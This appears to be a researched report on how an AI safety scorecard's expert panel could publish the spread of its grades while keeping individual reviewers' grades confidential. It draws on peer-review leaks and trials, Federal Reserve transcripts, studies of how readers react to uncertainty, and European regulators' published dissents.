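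A leak in November 2025 showed why ICLR keeps reviewers anonymous. A fault in OpenReview exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for more than 10,000 submissions, and someone circulated the data. ICLR reported that outsiders had harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes. One person posted comments naming the reviewers on 600 papers. ICLR (2026) later wrote that reviewers had felt pressure to change their scores.

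The leaked names had given people a way to pressure particular reviewers, so ICLR's organisers froze the discussion, restored the scores to what they were before it began, and gave every paper a new area chair. They kept the scores public, as ICLR had long done.

Reviewers can still worry about being identified when their names are hidden. In Rao and colleagues' survey of 2,385 people involved in peer review, about a third of reviewers feared being identified when a conference released their reviews. ICLR had 18,054 reviewers in 2026, so a low score alone doesn't reveal who gave it. But if a panel publishes the names of its seven experts, and one of them has publicly called a company reckless, readers may think they know who gave that company the F.

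## What happens when experts' disagreement is made public?

Experts behave differently when the public can see who said what, but publishing their judgments without names seems to affect their behavior much less. Readers mostly accept a numerical range around a figure, but they react worse to a vague warning or to experts who contradict each other. This evidence comes from studies of central banking, academic journals and news reports, none of which tested an AI safety scorecard.

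### The arguments on each side

Publishers have four reasons to keep disagreement private. Reviewers may be franker if outsiders can't see their grades. A company can't retaliate against a reviewer for an F it doesn't know about. Some experts may refuse to join a panel that would expose their grades. Finally, a single grade is clear to the public, whereas a spread from A to F might suggest that the experts don't know how safe a company is.

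One argument for disclosing disagreement is that a C alone misrepresents a panel on which only one of seven reviewers chose that grade. Another is that reviewers have more reason to prepare their judgments well if they expect readers to see them.

Publishing reviewers' comments also lets readers check how the publisher used them. When the Future of Life Institute presented one reviewer's comment about Anthropic as the panel's view of four companies, readers could not compare that claim with the full set of comments. One respondent to the *Survey on open peer review* valued published reviews because they let readers see whether one reviewer wanted to reject a paper that the editor accepted. Almost two-thirds of the survey's respondents thought that published reviews give readers useful information.

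The two sides conflict most directly over candour. A published spread of grades is accurate only if reviewers grade as they would have in private.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Some of the best evidence on candour comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

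Alan Greenspan, the committee's chairman, had warned Congress that publicity would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) tested this by comparing the four years before the discovery with the four years after it, using software to measure what the 19 people on the committee at the time talked about and how they talked about it.

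Each meeting had two main discussions. In the first, members gave views of the economy that they had spent weeks preparing. In the second, they responded to Greenspan's proposal for interest rates. After the discovery, the meetings became more scripted, much as Greenspan had feared. In the second discussion, members made about 16 percent fewer separate statements and asked fewer questions, but they spoke for longer and used more numbers.

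Other things also changed in those years, including the economy and how staff edited the transcripts. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with experienced ones, since newer members have more of a reputation to build and should react more strongly to publicity.

| Discussion | How newer members changed, relative to experienced ones |
|---|---|
| The economy, mostly prepared | More numbers and a wider range of topics |
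| Interest rates, in response to the chairman | More numbers, but fewer statements and questions, a narrower range of topics and less language that signals dissent |

In the first discussion, a newcomer's use of numbers rose by 4.2 more per meeting than that of a colleague with 20 more years' experience. This difference is about half the average of 8.3 before the discovery. Hansen and colleagues interpret the changes in the first discussion as better preparation and the loss of debate in the second as conformity.

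To compare the benefit of preparation with the harm from conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how well each member's topics predicted what colleagues talked about later. By this measure, newer members gained influence over their colleagues, including Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the benefit was at least as large as the harm, though they don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

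Both effects are less certain than they sound. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a made-up discovery date in October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the first discussion rose by a similar amount, although the increase was not statistically significant. They also estimated dissent from the topics members discussed. Earlier researchers had read the transcripts and recorded who voiced disagreement. In that record, the difference between newer and experienced members was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

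Publicity could also make experts exaggerate their differences. Hansen and colleagues describe economic theories in which people who doubt their own ability stay close to the group, while those confident in it take unusual positions to look clever. An AI safety panel may have both kinds of members. A reviewer known for severe warnings might also hesitate to be seen giving a company a B. The spread of signed grades could therefore be narrower or wider than the reviewers' actual disagreement.

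The transcripts name the speaker of every remark, which exposes people far more than a list of unnamed grades does. The AI Safety Index's reviewers also seem to grade separately, so publicity has less debate to discourage. For panels that do meet, Hansen and colleagues point to a compromise at the Bank of England, whose interest-rate committee members debate freely on one day and read out prepared statements on the next. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after an eight-year delay, but not of the first. A scorecard could likewise publish its reviewers' final grades and written reasons while keeping their discussion private.

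### Trials of signed and published reviews

Anonymity doesn't guarantee useful criticism. Trish Groves, an editor at the medical journal *BMJ*, recalls that in 1989 some reviews were so rude or destructive that she cut out the highlights with scissors, glued them to a new sheet and sent authors a photocopy. Groves argues that naming reviewers has made the process fairer. Karim Khan, arguing against her, worries that it stops reviewers from being completely frank.

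The *BMJ* ran two randomised trials relevant to this question. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports the first. Each paper had two reviewers, and the journal asked one, chosen at random, to agree to be named to the paper's authors.

In the second trial, reviewers already signed their reports to authors. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might*) told about half of them that the signed report might also appear on the journal's website.

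A later study, *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019), examined five journals that began publishing their reviews but let reviewers withhold their names. This arrangement more closely resembles a panel whose grades appear without the reviewers' names.

| Study | What reviewers had to accept | Review quality, out of 5 | Willingness to review |
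|---|---|---|---|
| van Rooyen and colleagues, 1999, 113 papers | Authors would learn their name | 3.09 if named, 3.06 if anonymous | 35% declined if named, 23% if anonymous |
| van Rooyen and colleagues, 2010, 471 papers | Their signed review might appear online | 3.40 if online, 3.36 if not | 55% declined, with no comparison group |
| Bravo and colleagues, 2019, 18,525 reviews | The journal would publish their review, with or without their name | Not scored | No significant effect |

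Neither trial found that openness significantly changed the quality of reviews. The quality scale measures things such as how constructive a review is and how well it supports its comments, but it doesn't measure whether those comments are correct. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a literature review, cites another trial, at a psychiatry journal, in which signed reviews were significantly better. In the second *BMJ* trial, reviewers spent an average of 182 minutes on reviews that might appear online, compared with 157 minutes on others.

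The trials are less informative about whether reviewers become more lenient when they are named. In the first trial, named reviewers recommended publishing 56 percent of papers and anonymous reviewers 51 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from 9 points lower to 19 points higher for named reviewers, so the result does not rule out that they are considerably more lenient.

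The refusal rates are also weaker evidence about recruitment than they appear. The 12-point difference in the first trial was barely statistically significant, and only nine of the 44 people who declined to review under their own name said their main reason was opposition to open review. In the second trial, people declined before they knew whether their review might go online, so nobody can tell how many would have declined anyway. About 72 percent of the first-choice reviewers who declined in that trial were too busy or never replied.

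That trial also could only test people who had already accepted the risk of publication, and they may be more careful or less easily intimidated than those who did not take part. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, found seven randomised trials of open review, but only this one involved publication. The other six revealed reviewers' names only to authors or fellow reviewers.

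At the five journals Bravo and colleagues studied, the share of people who agreed to review fell from 43.6 percent before the experiment to 30.9 percent during it. Comparable journals that did not take part had a similar decline, so the drop is not strong evidence against publishing reviews. After allowing for the trend, Bravo and colleagues found that publication had no significant effect on willingness to review, recommendations or the time reviewers took. The journals were not chosen at random, so the result is less secure than one from a randomized trial, but the comparison group makes it fairly persuasive.

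Only 8.1 percent of these reviewers agreed to publish their names. Those who did gave noticeably more favourable recommendations, probably because they chose whether to sign after writing the review, and people with positive reviews risked less by being named. Signed comments are therefore a poor sample of what a whole panel thinks. The AI Safety Index may have the opposite bias, since most of its signed comments criticise the companies.

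The *BMJ* also checked whether open review harmed reviewers by asking authors and reviewers to report, in confidence, any trouble it caused. It received one report in nearly five years. But general medicine has a huge pool of reviewers, who may never deal with a particular author again. AI safety is a much smaller field, and its reviewers may depend on jobs, research funding or model access from the companies they grade.

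### When reviewers' names leak

The OpenReview leak of November 2025 better shows what can happen when people with a stake in the result learn who the reviewers are. Harassment and bribe offers followed, and ICLR also reported attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers. The stolen data covered 45 percent of the conference's submissions.

OpenReview fixed the fault about an hour after ICLR learned of it on November 27, but people may have been exploiting it since November 11. ICLR therefore reset every score rather than undoing only the latest changes.

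According to ICLR's later account, many of the threats and other abuses came from outside its community. ICLR banned the members who had taken part and rejected their papers. Acceptances then followed reviewers' opinions much as they had in earlier years, which ICLR took as a sign that its response had worked. Pressure could still have affected some individual papers without changing the overall pattern.

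The OpenReview data leak did much less damage where reviewers had already finished. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes the effect on its own process as "very minor" because nearly all of its reviews were final by then. Only a few late reviews could have been improperly influenced. This suggests that reviewers are most vulnerable to such influence when outsiders know their names before their scores are final.

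A scorecard's publisher can reduce that risk by keeping everything private until the grades are final. But an AI company may still want to retaliate afterwards, or to get softer treatment next time from reviewers who serve again. Stuart Russell and David Krueger, for example, sat on both the first AI Safety Index panel and the latest.

The machine learning conferences responded to the leak by defending anonymity. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* calls the confidentiality of peer review fundamental. In *To Our Reviewers* (2025), ICML told the reviewers it was recruiting for its next conference that it would not tolerate harassment or the misuse of leaked information. Both conferences still publish anonymous reviews, so they consider confidentiality compatible with showing readers how reviewers disagreed.

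### How readers react to a range

A publisher might still worry that showing its reviewers' disagreement would reduce the public's trust in it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested a similar worry about statistics in four online experiments with 4,249 people.

In the first, some participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A further group read instead that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Van der Bles and colleagues then asked how far participants trusted the number and the people behind it. The pooled results of all four experiments, in standard deviations, were:

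| What readers saw | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A statement that the number could be higher or lower | −0.55 | −0.21 |

By the usual conventions, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. The range slightly reduced trust in the number and had practically no effect on trust in the source. The vague statement reduced trust in both more than the range did.

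Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. One version of an article gave the unemployment rate as 3.9 percent, with a range from 3.7 to 4.1. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and in the statisticians did not change significantly. In an experiment on migration figures, a contested subject, people who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less overall, but seeing a range affected their trust no differently from other people's.

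A newer and larger study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), supports these results. The researchers gave 10,519 people in 12 countries an estimate that 17 percent of those aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 percent may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it had no effect on trust in the source. A vague statement of uncertainty again reduced trust in both the number and the source.

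However, Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which showing a range for predicted COVID-19 deaths reduced people's general trust in scientists. In their own second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, ranges had only a minimal effect on trust, even for predictions.

If the same holds for scorecards, the AI Safety Index's occasional remarks that "reviewers diverged" may be the riskiest way to report a disagreement. Readers learn from them that something is uncertain, but not how uncertain it is.

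But printing a range may not be enough to inform readers. In one of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, some participants saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. Most people don't know whether a range of 142,000 is wide for an unemployment figure. Letter grades are more familiar, so readers would probably see that C− to C+ is narrow and F to A is wide, but nobody has tested this on a scorecard.

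### How readers react to experts who disagree

Readers may find a range on a scorecard harder to accept than one around an unemployment figure, which reflects the limits of a survey. The scorecard's range would show that experts who had seen the same evidence reached different conclusions.

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 48 experiments and separated uncertainty expressed as error ranges or probabilities from disagreement among scientists. Error ranges and probabilities had only positive effects or none. Most of the negative effects, such as lower credibility, came from experiments that showed scientists disagreeing, and none of those experiments found a positive effect.

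Making experts' disagreement public can also weaken support for action. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) describes a survey experiment that varied scientists' apparent certainty. Even a modest amount of dissent reduced support for environmental policy. This should concern a publisher like the Future of Life Institute, which wants its index to encourage regulation as well as inform readers.

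Newer research suggests that the effects are usually small. In *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) tested how 2,247 Americans responded to several kinds of uncertainty, including expert disagreement, about climate change, labels on genetically modified food and machinery hazards. Describing findings as uncertain usually had no significant effect on belief, credibility or what people intended to do.

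*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined the results of 43 articles. Disagreement among experts had an effect of −0.12 standard deviations, while admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09. An effect of −0.12 would be hard to notice in any one reader but could matter for a campaign that needs a narrow majority.

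The effect of disagreement also depends on the critic's expertise. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, each with just over 100 people, who read about a scientist's claim and a source who disputed it. Participants trusted the scientist more when the critic lacked relevant expertise. Scorecard readers could not dismiss a dissenting reviewer so easily, because the publisher chose every panel member as an expert.

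A loss of trust isn't always bad. Panel B's seven grades ranged from A to F, so the disagreement is real, and readers who trust the panel's C less after seeing those grades understand it better. Van der Bles and colleagues similarly argue that it is reasonable to trust a statistic less after learning how uncertain it is. Climate change is a different case, because nearly all the relevant scientists agree that humans are causing the warming, and a report that gives a few dissenters equal space misleads its readers.

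The experiments mostly measured whether people trusted a claim, not whether they trusted it the right amount. A better test for scorecards would show some readers grades from a panel that agreed and others grades from a panel that disagreed, then ask both groups how likely a second panel would be to give the same result.

### A named panel with unnamed grades

The leak, and the small share of journal reviewers willing to sign their reviews, are good reasons for the AI Safety Index to keep hiding who gave which grade. AI companies already know the seven reviewers' names and could pressure the whole panel, but they can't easily single out its harshest member.

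Those reasons don't justify hiding how far apart the grades were, except when the spread reveals what each reviewer gave. For example, a company that learns its grades in a domain were all Fs knows that every reviewer in that domain failed it. ICLR kept its scores public even after the leak, and Bravo and colleagues found that reviewers behaved much the same when journals published their reports without requiring names.

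Accountability is a weaker reason to publish unnamed grades than signed ones. The transcripts could affect Federal Reserve members' reputations, but nobody can hold an anonymous reviewer responsible for a careless D. Publishing the spread of grades would put more pressure on the publisher than on its reviewers. For example, the publisher could not easily report that "the panel" considers a company's safety plans worthless if two of the seven grades were Bs. Readers would still need the comments themselves to check whether a particular comment came from one reviewer or several.

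The need for a clear public message can also be a reason to disclose reviewers' grades, because confidentiality hides agreement as well as disagreement. If a report shows that a company's grades ranged from F to D+, readers learn that no reviewer gave it even a C, which is a stronger criticism than an average of D−.

The argument that more openness would deter experts from joining the panel is the hardest to settle from outside, because the published index doesn't show who would refuse. The Future of Life Institute could ask its current reviewers whether they would have joined a more open panel. Van Rooyen and colleagues note that more reviewers say they would refuse a hypothetical change than actually refuse once a journal introduces it, so the answers would probably overstate the problem.

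## How could a panel of seven publish its spread and keep individual grades confidential?

ICLR can publish anonymous scores safely because it has thousands of reviewers. With a panel of seven, readers can sometimes work out who gave which grade. The risk depends on how many people graded a domain, what else the publisher releases and what the reviewers have said in public. The options below run roughly from least to most revealing.

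| What the publisher prints | What a reader learns | Who could be identified |
|---|---|---|
| Number of graders per domain | How many judgments the grade rests on | Nobody, unless only one or two people graded |
| Range | The highest and lowest grades | Everyone, if the two are the same |
| Standard deviation | How far a typical grade is from the mean | Everyone, if it is zero |
| List of grades without names | Whether the panel split into camps or had one outlier | A reviewer whose public views match an extreme grade |
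| Unsigned minority note | Why some reviewers disagreed | An author with a distinctive argument or phrase |
| Table of grades under pseudonyms | Who grades severely, and whether reviewers rank the companies differently | A reviewer whose pattern of grades or domains is recognisable |
| Signed dissent | Who disagrees, and why | The signer |

A range of A to F fits Panel B, which was deeply split, but it also fits a panel with one A, five Cs and one F. Both panels have a mean of 2.0. Their standard deviations differ, at 1.41 and 1.15, but few readers would know how to interpret that, whereas a list of the grades makes the difference between the panels obvious.

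### What readers can work out

If two people graded a domain, each can calculate the other's grade from the mean. If the mean is 1.5, a reviewer who gave a C knows that the other gave a D. A company can do the same calculation if either reviewer tells it their grade.

With three graders, the mean alone no longer reveals a colleague's grade in most cases, but publishing the range as well can reveal all three grades. If the mean is 2.0, the lowest grade is 1.0 and the highest is 3.0, the remaining grade must be 2.0 because the three add up to 6.0. Readers then know that the reviewers gave a D, a C and a B, though not who gave which.

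Larger panels protect individual grades less than they appear to, because letter grades can take only a few values. Suppose six people graded a company, with a mean of 2.22, a lowest grade of D and a highest of B. The grades must add up to 13.3, and only six combinations of letter grades meet these conditions. Publishing a standard deviation of 0.69 as well leaves only one: B, B−, C+, C+, C and D. Rounding the standard deviation to 0.7 leaves two.

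A publisher that prints all these figures therefore reveals the list of grades to the few readers who can work it out, and might as well print the list itself. To keep the list private, the publisher should give the mean only as a letter and leave out the standard deviation.

Readers need other information to connect a grade to a name. If a list of seven grades contains one F, a random guess about who gave it has a one in seven chance of being right. If four of the reviewers have publicly praised the company, the chance is closer to one in three. Reviewers can also expose each other by disclosing their own grades. If the list contains two Fs and five reviewers announce that they passed the company, readers can tell that the other two gave the Fs. A panel should therefore agree in advance whether its members may discuss their own grades.

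Quotations also make reviewers easier to identify. A company can search reviewers' papers and interviews for an unusual phrase, and the pronoun "her" in the Summer 2025 index halved the number of possible authors. The publisher can avoid this by paraphrasing a sensitive comment and asking the reviewer to check the paraphrase.

Readers can also compare lists from successive editions. The Future of Life Institute added one reviewer, Robert Trager, in 2026. If it had published lists for both editions and one unusual grade had appeared in the second, people might have attributed it to him, perhaps wrongly.

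Pseudonyms are riskier when a reviewer keeps the same one throughout. A reviewer who graded nine companies in six domains gave 54 grades, and anyone who works out who gave one of them knows who gave them all. The domains can also help identify a reviewer, since the institute assigns reviewers to domains that match their expertise. A pseudonym that appears only under Governance and Accountability would point to the panel's few governance specialists.

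The publisher can shuffle the reviewers' pseudonyms for each domain, so that anyone who traces one grade to a reviewer learns at most nine of that reviewer's grades. Researchers could still calculate inter-rater reliability within a domain and tell whether reviewers differed in severity or in how they ranked the companies. They could no longer check whether the same person was severe in every domain, unless that person's grades were low enough to stand out in each one.

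### Minimum counts

Statistical offices have a similar problem with business data. If only two firms in a region make cement, each can subtract its own output from the regional total and learn its rival's. Offices therefore commonly withhold figures that cover too few firms, often fewer than three.

The Winter 2025 index required at least three graders per domain, which is a sensible minimum for a mean. Printing the lowest and highest grades as well gives two grades away, so a panel that wants the same protection for the rest needs two more people:

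minimum graders for an exact mean and a range = 3 + 2 = 5

With four graders, a reviewer who gave one of the two middle grades could calculate the other. With five, readers know only the sum of the three middle grades, but sometimes only one combination of grades produces that sum. The publisher should therefore have a computer list every combination that fits the figures it plans to print, and drop a figure if only one combination fits.

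A full list of grades hides only the reviewers' names, so no calculation can set the minimum number of graders needed to publish one. A minimum of five seems reasonable, since each reviewer then has at least four colleagues who might have given the same grade. But if all the reviewers give an F, the list reveals every reviewer's grade, however many reviewers there are. The publisher could withhold unanimous lists, but readers would soon learn that a missing list meant the reviewers had agreed. It is better for reviewers to agree beforehand that unanimous grades will be public.

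Statistical offices also check whether readers can recover a withheld figure by subtraction. The AI Safety Index's overall score is the average of six domain scores, so:

withheld domain score = 6 × overall score − sum of the other five domain scores

If a company's overall score of 2.00 is the average of six domain scores, and the five published ones add up to 10.50, the sixth must be about 1.50. Rounding the scores to two decimal places changes this result by less than 0.06. Withholding two domain scores prevents the calculation, as does publishing the overall result only as a letter grade.

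### Leaving out one reviewer at a time

A publisher can also test how much a grade depends on one person without publishing anyone's grade. In leave-one-out testing, it recalculates the mean once for each reviewer, omitting that reviewer each time:

mean without one reviewer = (number of reviewers × mean − omitted grade) ÷ (number of reviewers − 1)

Panel C's six C+s and one F add up to 13.8, which gives a mean of 1.97. Without the F, the mean is 13.8 ÷ 6, or 2.3. Without one of the C+s, it is 11.5 ÷ 6, or 1.92. The publisher then reports only how often the letter changes:

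| Panel | Full mean | Means with one reviewer left out | Letter changes if rounded to the nearest | Letter changes if rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, nearly unanimous | 2.00 | 1.95 to 2.05 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| B, split | 2.00 | 1.67 to 2.33 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| C, one outlier | 1.97 | 1.92 to 2.30 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The letter can change even when the reviewers didn't disagree much. If the publisher rounds down, Panel A's mean is exactly on the boundary between a C and a C−, so a drop of 0.05 changes the letter. The publisher should also give the size of the largest change. Panel A moves by one step, from C to C−, while Panel C moves by two, from C− to C+.

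The means recalculated without one reviewer must stay private. Anyone who knew Panel C's mean with all seven reviewers (1.97) and with one left out (2.3) could calculate 7 × 1.97 − 6 × 2.3, which is almost exactly 0, and conclude that the omitted reviewer gave an F.

To test a ranking, the publisher would recalculate it seven times, each time leaving out one reviewer's grades for all companies and domains. For example, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are at most 0.02 points apart in the 2026 index, and the institute could report in how many of the seven tests they change places. These tests can't detect a mistake that all the reviewers share, such as overlooking the same document.

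### Two European agencies that publish dissent

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the European Union. Each EU country appoints one member to its committee on human medicines, which can add up to five more experts. Under EMA's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024), the committee seeks consensus. If members can't reach it, approval needs votes from more than half of all members entitled to vote; otherwise the opinion is negative. Members who disagree must give written reasons, which the agency publishes with their names.

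In July 2024 the committee rejected lecanemab (Leqembi), a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. The manufacturer, Eisai, asked for a re-examination and proposed to exclude patients with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. In November, 17 of 32 votes were in favour (EMA, 2024). If one of those 17 members had voted against, the committee would have rejected the drug again.

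EMA's *Assessment report* (2024) ends with the dissenters' joint statement. It has 16 signatures, 15 from members who voted against and one from the Norwegian member, who can state a position but has no vote.

Both sides used the same data. In the narrower group of patients, scans showed swelling or bleeding in 16.9 percent of those treated. About 2 percent had symptoms, and 0.8 percent had serious cases. The majority considered the rate of severe, serious or symptomatic cases acceptably low, given extra precautions such as a registry of all patients. The dissenters thought the drug's benefit, shown in a single main trial, was too small to justify a risk of death that the precautions could not eliminate. Readers can tell that the two sides differed mainly over how to weigh the evidence, but not which reasons mattered most to each dissenter, because all 16 signed the same text.

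*Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2020), the law that established the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), requires the authority to publish its panels' opinions with "minority opinions always being included". That clause does not require EFSA to name the members who held them.

A minority opinion from 2010 concerned bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and food cans. The official limit was a daily intake of 0.05 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, according to the trade publication FoodBev. One panel member agreed with the others that recent studies could not justify a lower limit, but thought the studies raised enough doubt about health effects that EFSA should call the limit temporary.

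The dissenter and the majority accepted the same number, so no measure of spread would have revealed their disagreement. Reviewers on an AI safety panel could likewise all give a company a C while one of them has serious doubts about the evidence. In 2015, EFSA did adopt a temporary limit for bisphenol A of 4 micrograms, less than a tenth of the old one. This doesn't prove that the dissenter was right in 2010, but by then readers had known about the doubt for five years.

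A minority opinion can also prompt further review. After two members of EFSA's biological hazards panel dissented in 2009 over antibiotic resistance genes, EFSA asked its panels whether their joint opinion needed clarification.

Dissent at EFSA seems to be rare. *Allergy risks not properly assessed for a recently authorised GM maize*, an article by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, calls strong disagreements there uncommon. It publicises a minority opinion by Jean-Michel Wal, formerly the allergy expert on EFSA's panel for genetically modified organisms, and accuses EFSA of taking shortcuts. Campaigners would probably quote a dissent from an AI safety panel in the same way, so the publisher should print it next to the majority's reasons.

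Governments appoint EMA's committee members, and 16 people signed the lecanemab statement together. A lone dissenter on a nonprofit's panel of seven would have less protection. The panel could require the dissenter to give written reasons, as EMA does, and let them decide whether to sign those reasons.

The publisher would also need a rule for who counts as a dissenter, because reviewers give grades instead of voting yes or no. It could invite a note from anyone whose grade is at least a full letter from the median. That would include only the reviewer who gave the F in Panel C, but six of the seven reviewers in Panel B, because that panel has no majority to dissent from. In a case like Panel B's, the publisher should ask each camp to explain its grades.

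### Why publishers should keep individual scores

A publisher that keeps only the averages cannot use most of these options. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a global bank rated ten platforms for building AI agents. A panel watched demonstrations and scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, including planning, memory and ease of use. Nobody kept the individual scores, so the researchers could not calculate inter-rater reliability.

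Ali and colleagues had to infer how many people rated each platform, using the same kind of arithmetic that outsiders can apply to the AI Safety Index. For example, an average of 7.44 fits nine raters (67 ÷ 9), and 4.33 fits three (13 ÷ 3). They estimate that the panels had between three and ten raters.

The individual scores would have been useful because the averages look suspicious. Eight of the nine dimensions correlated at 0.93 or higher with the total score, although some, such as a platform's memory and its support for common technical standards, should have little to do with each other. Ali and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which an impressive demonstration raised a platform's scores on everything. With each rater's scores, they could have checked whether the effect was present in most raters or only a few.

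They could still test different weights, which requires only the averages. They doubled the weight of evaluation and explainability in one test and the weight of ease of use in another, with smaller changes to other weights. All ten platforms stayed in the same three tiers, but some changed places within a tier. Without the individual scores, they could not test the effect of leaving out one rater.

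Ali and colleagues recommend keeping each rater's data and reporting reliability alongside the averages. For a safety scorecard, the record should include each grade as first submitted, any later change and the reason for it, the written justification, and the version of the evidence the reviewer read. The publisher can then tell a corrected mistake from a change of mind. The publisher should store reviewers' names separately from the grades, so one leak does not expose both.

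### A sample disclosure

The entry below is for an invented company, Northlake AI, and uses the six grades from the earlier example.

| Item | Published entry |
|---|---|
| Domain | Risk Assessment |
| Graders | 6 of the panel's 7 reviewers |
| Domain grade | C (mean 2.22, rounded down). The median is C+ |
| All grades | B, B−, C+, C+, C, D |
| Standard deviation | 0.69 |
| Leave-one-out test | The letter changes in 1 of 6 tests, from C to C+ |
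| Minority view, held by 2 of 6 | Northlake tests its models only after staff have started using them, so it should get little credit for the tests |
| Majority response, held by 4 of 6 | The late start is a serious weakness, but the tests are thorough and deserve partial credit |
| Quotation | "Outside testers had real access." Written by 1 reviewer. Of all 6, 5 agree and 1 has no view |

To get the counts, the publisher sends each statement, without its author's name, to everyone who graded the domain and asks whether they agree, disagree or have no view. It prints the counts wherever it repeats the statement, including in the summary and press release. The publisher attributes a view to "the panel" only if every grader agrees, and it doesn't apply a comment about one company to others without asking the graders again. Under these rules, the 2026 index could not have presented one reviewer's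 criticism of Anthropic as the panel's criticism of four companies.

Readers may suspect that whoever gave Northlake the D holds the minority view. Two reviewers hold that view, which makes each of them somewhat harder to identify. If only one did, the publisher should ask that reviewer before printing the view beside the grades, and could offer to move it to the general comments on the domain. Past reviewers for the Future of Life Institute graded on the understanding that their grades would stay confidential, so the institute should use a format like this only for new editions, or ask the earlier reviewers for permission first.
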